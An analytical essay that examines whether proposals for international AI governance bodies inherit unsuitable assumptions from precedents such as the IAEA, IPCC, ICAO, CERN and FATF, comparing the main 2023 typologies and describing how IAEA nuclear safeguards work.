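# Precedent bias in typologies of international AI institutions

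## What precedent bias means and how it could be shown

Precedent bias is the tendency of a design based on older institutions to keep assumptions that held for those institutions but do not hold for the new problem. It is a concern for proposals to create international bodies to govern artificial intelligence, which academics, companies and world leaders began to make in earnest in 2023. Many of these proposals are modelled on a precedent, which is an existing, past or once-proposed institution, and they may copy more of it than the proposer intended.

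No established literature uses the term "precedent bias". Several writers have made parts of the argument, some of them long before anyone proposed an AI agency. Combining those parts into a single criticism is an inference that nobody has published in this form.

Five precedents recur in the proposals:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dates from 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.
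- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) dates from 1947 and sets common standards for civil aviation.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988 and assesses published climate research for governments.
- CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, dates from 1954 and runs a shared particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) dates from 1989. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and reviews how well countries apply them.

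The habit persists. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) looks to the IAEA for credible compliance, the IPCC for science-based work on risk, and the World Health Organization for binding rules on reporting and emergencies.

A typology sorts possible institutions into a few types, usually by function, such as setting standards or monitoring compliance. An institutional model is the set of functions an author assigns to one imagined body, such as a scientific panel or an inspectorate. Sorting makes it easier to compare many proposals. Maas and Villalobos (2023), for example, fitted forty-nine into seven models in the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, asked in turn which benefits and risks need international management, which functions those require, and which organisations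 could best perform them. But a reader who chooses among the types will not choose an arrangement that none of them contains, so a gap does more damage in a typology than in a single proposal.

### The three claims

The charge bundles together three claims about what the precedents rest on.

- Countable materials: the precedents govern physical things that an inspector can count, weigh or seal, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone holding it can copy.
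- Slow technology: the precedents deal with technology that changes slowly enough for committees of governments to keep up, whereas AI systems change within months.
- State-only membership: governments hold all the seats, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI systems.

Critics have documented the underlying differences well, at least for the nuclear case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works consistently cite AI's intangible software, its speed, the dominant role of private industry, the difficulty of verification and the lack of agreement about the risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reduces the criticism of the IAEA analogy to three objections: AI is intangible, governments do not agree on the danger, and the IAEA has itself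 failed. Only the first overlaps with the claims above.

A difference between uranium and software leads to precedent bias only if the old assumption survives in the new design. An author who sees the difference and designs around it has avoided the error. An inherited feature can also be a deliberate choice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry might capture an AI regulator, and someone might cite that risk as a reason to keep companies off its board.

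The three claims need not all be true of the same bodies. The claim about countable materials fits the IAEA well but hardly fits the IPCC, which works on published research. The claim about slow technology is easier to apply to aviation than to CERN, which exists partly to advance its own instruments. The claim about state-only membership comes closest to fitting all five bodies, although FATF also admits two regional organisations. Evidence that the IAEA depends on counting uranium is therefore not evidence against a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC.

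Precedents may carry other assumptions too. Maas and Villalobos suspect that people who model proposals on decades-old organisations underestimate how much global governance has changed, because states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing bodies instead of founding new ones.

### How a precedent could bias a design

A precedent can bias a design only if it influenced the design process. Political scientists have had a similar debate about whether historical analogies shape leaders' decisions about war or merely justify decisions already made. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents on the American intervention in Vietnam to argue that analogies also helped leaders reason about what to do. Three of them (the Korean War, the Munich agreement with Hitler and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu) could account for the choices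 made in 1965. As The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* explains the idea, people use a historical case to understand a new situation, evaluate it and predict the results of an action.

Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argued instead that since the start of the War on Terror analogies have increasingly served to justify policies already chosen on ideological grounds. Someone writing an AI typology may start from the IAEA, or may work out the functions first and mention the IAEA afterwards as an illustration. In the second case, the precedent doesn't explain any of the typology's gaps. Khong's finding makes the first case plausible, but it comes from officials making decisions under the pressure of war, and scholars have more time to notice where a comparison fails.

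If precedents do shape the design, they could distort it in at least three ways.

Precedent bias could arise from recall, because some cases come to mind more readily than others. Earlier research found that people tend to retrieve past cases that share surface features with a new one and often miss cases with the same underlying structure, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* entry notes that others later disputed this. Mumford, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives more ordinary reasons why policymakers pick one analogy over another, such as first-hand experience or an event that marked their generation. A technology that might cause a global catastrophe brings to mind the atomic bomb, which in turn brings to mind the IAEA. Hatz judged nuclear models dominant among proposals about catastrophic risk. Maas and Villalobos listed thirty-five institutions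 that writers commonly invoke and another twenty-four that looked promising but had rarely been explored. There are therefore considerably more usable cases than the ones writers usually choose, though the neglected ones wouldn't necessarily have led to different designs.

Another is copying. An author usually wants one feature of a precedent but may copy others along with it. The psychologist Dedre Gentner writes in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* that the basic intuition behind analogy is that where two situations have substantial parallels, there are probably more. This intuition makes analogies informative, but it can also lead an author to copy a feature they don't want. For example, the IAEA's inspectors answer to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, 13 of them pre-selected for their nuclear capability, according to the case study in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).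 Someone who borrows the inspectors may also borrow a board of governments, even though inspection doesn't require a board made up only of governments.

The last is redescription, in which people redefine the problem to fit the institution. Maas (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, comes closest to making this charge in print. Maas argues that comparing a future AI body to the IAEA, the IPCC, the World Trade Organization or CERN often tacitly compares AI to whatever that organisation deals with. This influences which AI problems people think need global governance, whether they think those problems need a new organisation, and whether they think founding one is feasible. For example, someone with the IAEA in mind looks for AI's equivalent of uranium and finds compute, the computing power that developers buy as specialised chips. They then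 treat AI governance as a matter of tracking chips and give less attention to anything that chip-tracking cannot reach, such as a trained model that someone has already released.

However, redescription is hard to distinguish from insight. Chips may be the best available means of controlling AI, and the nuclear comparison may have helped people see that. Framing effects also have limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read "virus" leaned more towards public-health remedies, but most of them still preferred law and order.

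### Wendt's objection and the case for precedents

The broadest doubt about basing designs on past institutions predates the AI debate. *Driving with the Rearview Mirror* (Wendt, 2001) responded to the Rational Design project, a group of studies that explained why international institutions differ in features such as membership, scope and flexibility. Wendt argued that explaining past institutions is a different activity from making new ones, which concerns the future and always involves a choice of values. Designers therefore need to know how effective institutions are and which values to pursue, and the project had not set out to answer either question.

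Wendt was criticising a research programme, so applying his point to AI typologies extends it, though it carries over fairly directly. A list of precedents records what states once agreed to build, but does not show whether the resulting bodies worked or whether their purposes suit AI. Wendt asked for other kinds of knowledge in addition to historical knowledge, and did not tell designers to ignore history.

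There are good reasons not to ignore precedent. An existing institution has a record that shows what governments will tolerate, which an invented one cannot offer. The IAEA's first safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that they have since become extensive and intrusive, and that the agency now has 178 member states, against 193 in the United Nations. Wide membership also lends legitimacy, because most governments that hear a proposal for inspecting data centres already belong to a body that inspects nuclear plants. A precedent is also quick to explain, since a phrase like "an IAEA for AI" can replace a long description, though Mumford warns that such shortcuts tempt people to choose their cases selectively and to drop the context.

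Hatz goes further and argues that a precedent can be useful without being similar. In the works under review, nuclear history provided concepts for describing strategic rivalry, helped identify approaches that would fail, and made ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a result. Designers seem to find precedents hard to give up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for "institutional imagination" but builds on four historical arrangements, including the IAEA with its treaty.

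### Grading the gaps

Hatz also found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limitations. If the charge were only that authors overlook the differences, this would come close to refuting it for the nuclear precedent. But an author can name a problem on one page and leave the design untouched on the next, so a test has to separate noticing from solving. Three grades are enough for that:

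- A matter is a blind spot if the authors do not mention it at all.
- It is a known difficulty if they name it as a problem but do not solve it in their design.
- It is built in if some working part of the design deals with it, for example a rule that every technical standard lapses after a year unless experts renew it.

Ho, for instance, concedes that rapid progress in AI could make it hard for a standard-setting organisation to keep its standards up to date. Based on that passage alone, speed would count as a known difficulty.

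The best evidence for precedent bias is a paper overlooking a problem with following its precedent. If the paper's proposal solves the problem, that is evidence against bias. If the paper acknowledges the problem but leaves it unsolved, the evidence is ambiguous. The author may have kept the precedent's structure out of habit, or nobody may know how to solve the problem, and the text will often look the same in both cases.

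An omission should also count as evidence of precedent bias only where the institution's chosen function requires the missing thing. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, the closing article of the project that Wendt criticised, summarised eight case studies in a table with many empty cells. They cautioned that an empty cell was not missing negative evidence, because the matter was either irrelevant to that case or outside the study's focus. By the same reasoning, the absence of chip inspections from a proposal for a scientific panel is not a blind spot.

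### What the rival explanations predict

Political feasibility or disciplinary training could also explain the same gaps. Authors might leave out institutions they think governments would refuse, regardless of precedent. They might also design what their training has taught them to see, so an international lawyer might propose a treaty and a computer scientist a measurement tool.

Under precedent bias, the gaps should match what the precedents lacked. Under feasibility, they should match what states resist. These two predictions coincide for some matters and come apart for others:

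| | The precedents had it | The precedents lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| States would accept it | Neither predicts a gap | Only precedent bias predicts a gap |
| States would resist it | Only feasibility predicts a gap | Both predict a gap |

Voting seats for companies probably belong in the bottom right-hand corner, since the five precedents lack them and governments are reluctant to share voting power. If so, either precedent bias or infeasibility could explain their absence from a typology. Intrusive inspection is a more informative case because the IAEA has it but states tend to dislike it, which makes it less feasible. A typology that includes it has followed the precedent despite this obstacle.

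The influence of precedent is hard to separate from that of acceptability to states. Precedents exist because states agreed to them, so some of the features they lack are ones states had already refused. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own work, which covered only institutions that states had created. Failed proposals help a little. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it. If a typology adopts a feature of that plan, the reason can hardly be that the feature was acceptable to states.

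If the disciplinary account is right, gaps should vary with authors' training, even among authors who cite the same precedents. This account overlaps with precedent bias because training and experience influence which institutions come to mind. A lawyer who thinks first of the IAEA and then copies its board of governments would be an example of both.

Wendt and the Rational Design scholars disagreed about how to handle such overlaps. Koremenos and colleagues describe Wendt as wanting to pit theories against one another. They thought this exaggerates the conflict between explanations that are all incomplete, and preferred to ask what each can explain that the others cannot. Their question looks better for typologies, since feasibility could explain the missing company seats while precedent bias explains something else.

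They also acknowledge the risk of adjusting a theory until it fits the data. That risk is greater here, because a critic with dozens of institutions to choose from can nearly always find one that lacked whatever a given typology lacks. The prediction is meaningful only if the critic takes the list of precedents from the typology's own text before looking for the gaps.

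## How the two main typologies were built

The two main classifications of possible international AI institutions both date from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed four models. A review by Maas and Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI then sorted other people's proposals, including those four, into seven models.

Both groups were writing while AI executives and politicians were publicly calling for an IAEA for AI, so they may have taken their precedents from that debate instead of from earlier scholarship.

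### The debate of spring 2023

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI far beyond human ability. The agency would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test their compliance with safety standards and limit how widely developers deployed them. Companies could first adopt parts of this scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as examples of earlier technologies that might threaten human existence, but the IAEA was the only institution they named.

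António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea at a press briefing in June. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA but stressed that only member states could create one. Asked to expand, he praised the IAEA as a solid, knowledge-based institution with some regulatory functions, and did not mention inspections. He also warned that fixed norms in such a fast-moving field could be out of date the next day, and wanted governments, companies and civil society to keep revising softer rules together. He seems to have wanted an expert body with some authority, modelled much more loosely on the IAEA than the one OpenAI proposed.

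Guterres probably got the idea at least partly from industry. He mentioned a recent meeting between his senior managers and OpenAI's chief executive. Reuters reported in *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, published by The New Arab, that he was backing a proposal by AI executives that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported.

It is less clear that Ho and colleagues did the same. They cite both OpenAI's post and the UN briefing, but they also thank the participants of a seminar where they discussed early work in September 2022, eight months before the post. It is not known which precedents that work contained. Ideas may also have passed from researchers to executives. Miles Brundage of OpenAI is a co-author of the typology, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thank him in their post.

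The main precedents were in use well before 2023. Maas and Villalobos recount that in 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. Hatz cites ten works, besides Maas and Villalobos's review, that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI. Scholars had this idea before the debate, since Nindler wrote about it in 2019 and Simon Chesterman in 2021. The other eight works appeared in 2023 or later. The debate probably encouraged more scholars to write about the idea, although writing on AI governance would have grown anyway after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

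Hatz also noticed that earlier studies often looked at the nuclear scientists' warnings and uncertain attempts at control in the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently turn to the IAEA and the arms control treaties. Hatz links this change to the rapid development of AI, which writers increasingly treat as a strategic technology.

The debate could explain only one of the five main precedents, the IAEA. Neither OpenAI's post nor Guterres's remarks on the proposed agency mention ICAO, the IPCC, CERN or FATF.

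### Eight functions and four models

Ho and colleagues begin with reasons AI might need international governance, and match functions to them. Some countries lack the computing power and training to benefit from AI, so someone may have to distribute access. Developers may not want to export if rules differ between countries, which is a reason for common standards. Misuse and accidents have effects across borders, so a state cannot protect itself by regulating only its own companies. States may also regulate too little for fear of falling behind their rivals, in which case an agreement would need someone to monitor compliance. Controlling inputs such as chips is mainly a longer-term measure, for when falling costs put dangerous systems within reach of many more actors.

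This reasoning yields eight functions in two groups. The first four rows of the table below cover research, development and the spread of technology, and the last four cover international rules and their enforcement. Ho and colleagues rated each function "yes", "maybe" or "no" against four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks. The table omits the "no" ratings.

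| Function | Objectives rated "yes" | Objectives rated "maybe" | Existing efforts in 2023 | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | None | Safety | None listed | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Benefits, safety | None | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | None | Benefits, safety, geopolitics | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
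| Distribute and enable access to AI | Benefits | Safety, geopolitics | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Harmonisation, safety | None | ISO and IEC, two standards organisations | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Support implementation of standards | Harmonisation, safety | None | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Geopolitics | Safety | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
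| Control inputs | Geopolitics | Safety | Semiconductor export controls | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

The four proposed bodies each come with precedents:

- The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what is known about advanced AI. Its precedents are the IPCC, the equivalent panel for biodiversity (IPBES) and the Scientific Assessment Panel, which studies the ozone layer.
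- The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. Its main precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and FATF.
- The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that lack it. Its precedents are Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries; the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank; and the Atomic Development Authority, the body that the Baruch Plan would have created.
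- The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on safety together. Its precedents are CERN and ITER, an international scientific collaboration on a similar scale.

The Collaborative has the most varied precedents because it is meant both to spread the benefits of AI and to hold a dangerous technology under legitimate control. Gavi and the Global Fund, which are public-private partnerships, suit the first purpose. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies, and the Collaborative might similarly contract with AI companies for access at fair prices. The fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority suit the second purpose, for which the Collaborative might offer safe AI to countries that agree to stricter regulation, or use its own systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. Ho and colleagues admit that the two purposes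 conflict, because a body that distributes powerful AI widely may also spread its dangers.

### Whether the functions came first

The order of the paper suggests that Ho and colleagues worked out the functions first and then looked for precedents to illustrate them, which would count against precedent bias. The pages that derive the eight functions use no older institution as a model. The original table has a row for existing AI efforts but none for precedents, which first appear in four footnotes to the executive summary.

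Precedent seems to have influenced how the eight functions were grouped into four bodies. Ho and colleagues say that the functions could be split among institutions in several ways, so the functions alone did not determine the grouping. They describe their four models as having "internal synergies" and "precedents in existing organizations". A coherent grouping with no historical precedent would have met only the first half of that description. They also say that they drew on existing organisations and proposals when describing the models.

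The precedents seem to have mattered more for some bodies than for others. ICAO, FATF and the International Telecommunication Union appear as examples of organisations that do similar work to the Governance Organization. The wording is a little stronger for the Collaborative, which "could draw inspiration" from its precedents, and stronger still for the Safety Project, which "would be modeled after" CERN and ITER. Even the Safety Project would differ from its models, which are collaborations between governments, by also using experts from companies and civil society.

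Controlling inputs is a useful test because it is the function that fits the Governance Organization's precedents least well. Ho and colleagues assign it to that body in their table, but in their detailed description the body only sets standards, supports their implementation and monitors compliance. They mention computing power there mostly as a way to make monitoring easier. The closest precedent is the Atomic Development Authority, which would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy, but they cite it under the Collaborative instead. Input control may have received less attention because the chosen precedents did not perform it. But Ho and colleagues also regard it as a measure for later, which would explain the brief treatment just as well.

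A finished paper doesn't show the order in which its authors had their ideas. Someone who started from ICAO could afterwards list "set standards", "support implementation" and "monitor compliance" as abstract functions, since that is roughly what ICAO does. Still, the text best fits a mixed account, in which the problems of AI suggested the functions and the precedents influenced how the authors combined them. If so, precedent bias is more likely in the design of each body than in the list of functions. Ho and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive and their grouping may not be the most promising one.

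### Seven models from other people's proposals

Maas and Villalobos started from what others had already written. They describe the functions of each of their seven models and summarise the forty-nine AI proposals along with the criticisms. They also list the thirty-five institutions that writers commonly cite as examples and the twenty-four promising ones that writers rarely mention. The table gives some of the examples.

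| Model | Common examples | Rarely explored examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC, IPBES, Scientific Assessment Panel | World Meteorological Organization, the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Climate treaty conferences, OECD, G7, G20 | Codex Alimentarius Commission (food standards), ISO |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization, ICAO, IAEA, FATF | World Bank, the European air-pollution monitoring programme |
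| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, export-control groups | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the secretariat for trade in endangered species |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board, Interpol's "red notice" alerts | World Health Organization (WHO) emergency warnings |
| International joint research | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | James Webb Space Telescope |
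| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, Global Fund, IAEA fuel bank | UN Climate Technology Centre |

The proposals vary widely in ambition. Mulgan and others suggested a Global AI Observatory that would keep a database of incidents and publish an annual report. Miotti suggested a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, together with a moratorium on large systems elsewhere. Some proposals mix precedents. Gutierrez borrowed from the IPCC, Interpol and the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. Some of the common examples under norm-setting are not intergovernmental bodies, including ICANN, which makes internet policy, and the Forest Stewardship Council.

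The two typologies agree closely on precedents. For scientific consensus, both name the IPCC, IPBES and the Scientific Assessment Panel. For distributing benefits, Maas and Villalobos name Gavi, the Global Fund and the IAEA fuel bank, all of which Ho and colleagues had named for the Collaborative. Maas and Villalobos discuss Ho and colleagues' paper under five of their seven models, so some of the shared examples probably come from it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had chosen their examples independently.

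### Five approaches, of which the review covers mainly one

Maas and Villalobos distinguish five ways to govern AI internationally:

1. Rely on national regulation that has effects abroad, such as export controls on chips or European rules that foreign companies end up following.
2. Apply existing international law and institutions to AI as they are.
3. Adapt existing institutions, for example by giving the G20 a committee to coordinate AI governance.
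4. Create new institutions on the model of past or existing ones.
5. Create entirely new kinds of institution.

They chose to review mainly the fourth approach and, to a lesser extent, the fifth. They thought new institutions might be better placed to deal with the novelty and high stakes of advanced AI, and that the attention AI was receiving in 2023 made governments more open to founding them. They pointed to support from government representatives, international organisations and the AI industry. The public debate therefore influenced the review's scope more clearly than its choice of precedents.

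This choice makes one version of the charge circular, because a review that looks for institutions based on precedents will find them. The seven models cannot show that writers on AI governance in general depend on the past, since those who preferred to adapt an existing body or rely on national law would mostly fall outside the review. The review is better evidence of which precedents people choose once they have decided to create something new.

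### What the review leaves out, and why

Maas and Villalobos openly list thirteen kinds of body that they do not cover in detail:

- non-governmental organisations such as Amnesty International
- political and economic unions such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- military alliances such as NATO
- international courts such as the International Criminal Court
- bodies that settle disputes between states
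- cartels such as OPEC
- organisations that carry out policy or deliver services, such as the UN Development Programme
- organisations that gather and publish data
- disaster relief organisations
- organisations that train officials
- organisations that promote norms
- organisations that raise awareness
- organisations that support other international organisations

They also set aside treaties that create no institution. They left out the thirteen kinds of body because writers on AI governance rarely proposed them at the time.

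An omission therefore means something different in each typology. Ho and colleagues were designing institutions and could include whatever they liked, so a gap in their four models reflects either their judgement or what didn't occur to them. Maas and Villalobos had to report the field accurately. If nobody had proposed a military alliance for AI, listing one beside the IAEA model would have misled readers. A gap in their seven models therefore mostly reflects what was missing from the forty-nine proposals they reviewed.

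Maas and Villalobos had some freedom, since they picked the twenty-four rarely explored examples themselves. Each example fits under one of the seven models, but the review's format required that, so we can infer little from it about what else they could have imagined.

A simple version of precedent bias does not easily explain the thirteen exclusions. All of these kinds of body already exist, so a lack of precedents cannot be why people seldom proposed them for AI. Perhaps people thinking about a dangerous technology recall inspectors more readily than courts or relief agencies, which would be a bias in recall. Or perhaps writers did consider some of these bodies and saw no use for them, which is plausible for cartels. The list of exclusions is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

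The exclusions are also less complete than they appear. The World Meteorological Organization is on the list as a gatherer of data, but it is also one of the rarely explored examples of scientific consensus-building. Nemitz's proposal includes an international court, and Gutierrez's includes an arbitration board that would hear complaints from AI developers. Maas and Villalobos placed these proposals under other models, so courts and dispute settlement do appear in the typology.

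They found that most of the proposals were vague and did not work out the specific features an institution would need, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Detailed proposals are a fairer test of precedent bias. If a two-page proposal for an "IAEA for AI" gives companies no role, its author may have copied the IAEA's membership without thinking about it, or may not have worked out membership yet.

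### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The best-known precedents have hardly changed. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, still names the IAEA, CERN and the IPCC as popular candidates. The essay reviews a 2025 book by Maas, who co-wrote the seven-model typology. In the book, Maas complains that responses to new technology are often "grounded in shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions", which comes close to accusing regulators of precedent bias.

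Later writers also reuse the 2023 typologies, which helps keep their precedents in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* relies on Maas and Villalobos's seven models when it discusses an IAEA-like body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises Ho and colleagues' four models and notes that each has precedents. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews proposals for AI treaties, also uses the IAEA as its example of a relevant existing institution.

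Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines four institutions, two of them modelled on nuclear precedents. An International AI Agency would follow the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement would follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The other two are national regulation of the largest AI projects and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to build advanced AI. Belfield says he borrows nuclear models because training the most advanced AI takes huge, costly and visible facilities. He adds that his scenarios would be much less compelling if that stopped being true. Readers can therefore check whether the precedent still applies, which is harder when a proposal names a precedent without giving a reason for it.

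Some newer lists are longer. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which proposes a framework centred on the United Nations, draws lessons from six organisations: the IAEA, the IPCC, the WHO, the World Trade Organization (for dispute settlement), and ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (for common standards and accident investigation). It does not include CERN or FATF. It says that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing models and needs new approaches to areas such as algorithmic transparency and cross-border data flows.

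Two of these additions already appear in the 2023 review, where Maas and Villalobos listed the WHO's emergency warnings as a rarely explored example and bodies that settle disputes between states as a kind they did not cover. The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, was also a rarely explored example in 2023, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* ranks it and its treaty beside the IAEA and the NPT as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Authors have evidently looked beyond the usual five bodies, but the OPCW is not a very different kind of institution, since it is, like the IAEA, a treaty-based inspectorate for a weapons technology.

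A more substantial change is that researchers can now classify institutions that deal with AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) uses public documents to compare the members, rules and purposes of fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, including the organisation in the title, which China has proposed. The comparison shows where a new body would fit among existing AI institutions without first likening it to a nuclear or aviation body.

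## The IAEA: inspection built on countable materials

Writers usually choose the IAEA as a precedent when they want somebody to check what AI developers are doing. It also fits the claim about countable materials better than the other precedents do, because its inspectors count and weigh uranium and plutonium. But they also use other methods, some of which the agency added after its accounting missed a secret weapons programme.

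### How safeguards work

The IAEA applies safeguards in a country under an agreement with its government. Most of these agreements are with states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have no nuclear weapons, and they cover all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. Going by the IAEA's brochure *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, the process runs roughly as follows:

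1. The state declares its nuclear material. It sends in accounting reports, gives advance notice of transfers and describes the design of each facility.
2. Inspectors audit the accounts, much as they would audit a bank. They compare the facility's books with the state's reports, then check that the material is really there. They count items, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories in Austria.
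3. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A tutorial from NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the examples of cameras in stores of used fuel and seals on reactor components. Inspectors come back to collect the recordings and check the seals, and some equipment transmits its data remotely.
4. Inspectors also look for things the state has not declared. They compare the building with its declared design and wipe up dust, which may hold traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Colleagues at headquarters study satellite images.
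5. The agency raises any anomalies with the state, draws a conclusion about each country and reports every year to its Board of Governors.
6. If a state has broken its agreement, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

The agency can find violations and report them to the UN Security Council, but governments decide what to do about them. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, uses Iran as an example. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, inspectors found Iran in violation and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions led to negotiations, and then to a deal that took effect in 2016 and gave inspectors extensive access. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018.

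The IAEA does this work for 190 states with just over 275 inspectors, who cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. So few inspectors are enough partly because few peaceful uses of nuclear technology involve material that could be made into a weapon.

### How much missing material matters

No audit of a large plant balances exactly, so inspectors need to know how big a loss would be alarming. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The table gives some of these values from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

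| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency uses both columns to decide how often to inspect. It aims to visit often enough that nobody could remove a significant quantity between inspections without being caught, so a store of plutonium metal needs more frequent inspections than a store of ordinary reactor fuel.

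Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the significant quantity is often wrongly described as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, which it could hardly afford, so any change is politically charged. The threshold is therefore partly a compromise over money, but a very stable one. The uranium values in the agency's first glossary, published in 1980, are still in use.

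### Forty years of added powers

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" rarely say which period of the agency's history they mean, and the agency of 1957 was much weaker than today's. Its founding statute authorised it to set up safeguards, but it had no standard procedures until 1961. It replaced these in 1965 and extended the new ones in 1966 and 1968. Early safeguards agreements covered only the items they listed. The agency also missed some obvious early candidates for inspection. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, recounts that in 1958 American officials disagreed about who should safeguard their country's nuclear exports to Western Europe, and those who favoured Euratom, the European nuclear community, won.

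The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, extended safeguards to all nuclear material held by members without nuclear weapons, including material they had produced themselves. But inspectors still concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement under the treaty and still ran a clandestine weapons programme, which the IAEA later cited as a reason to look for undeclared material and activities as well. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states provide more information and inspectors get wider access. By mid-December 1999 the Board had approved 46 of these protocols for individual states, according to the IAEA.

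Mayhew (2023) describes much of this evolution as a reaction to outside events. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to found a weak AI agency and strengthen it later, because the evolution took forty years and AI changes much faster than that.

The Iraqi case also complicates the claim about countable materials. Counting was not enough even for uranium, because inspectors can only audit the material they know about. In the 1990s the agency mainly added a search for signs of hidden activity. Iraq had evaded the earlier system of keeping a register and checking it, so anyone who borrows only that part of the IAEA's approach also borrows its weakness.

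### The case against an IAEA for AI

Specialists in nuclear policy objected within weeks of OpenAI's post. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible, and that the paths to catastrophe were much less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. This objection would weaken if governments came to agree about the danger, and it does not depend on what AI is made of. Hatz also cites Stewart for two points about the technology itself: AI is digital and hard to detect, and private actors do much of the research.

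Afina and Lewis (2023) make the physical argument most directly in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a country that can't get these materials can't build a bomb. Routine inspections can also detect even tiny traces of them. AI is software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI.

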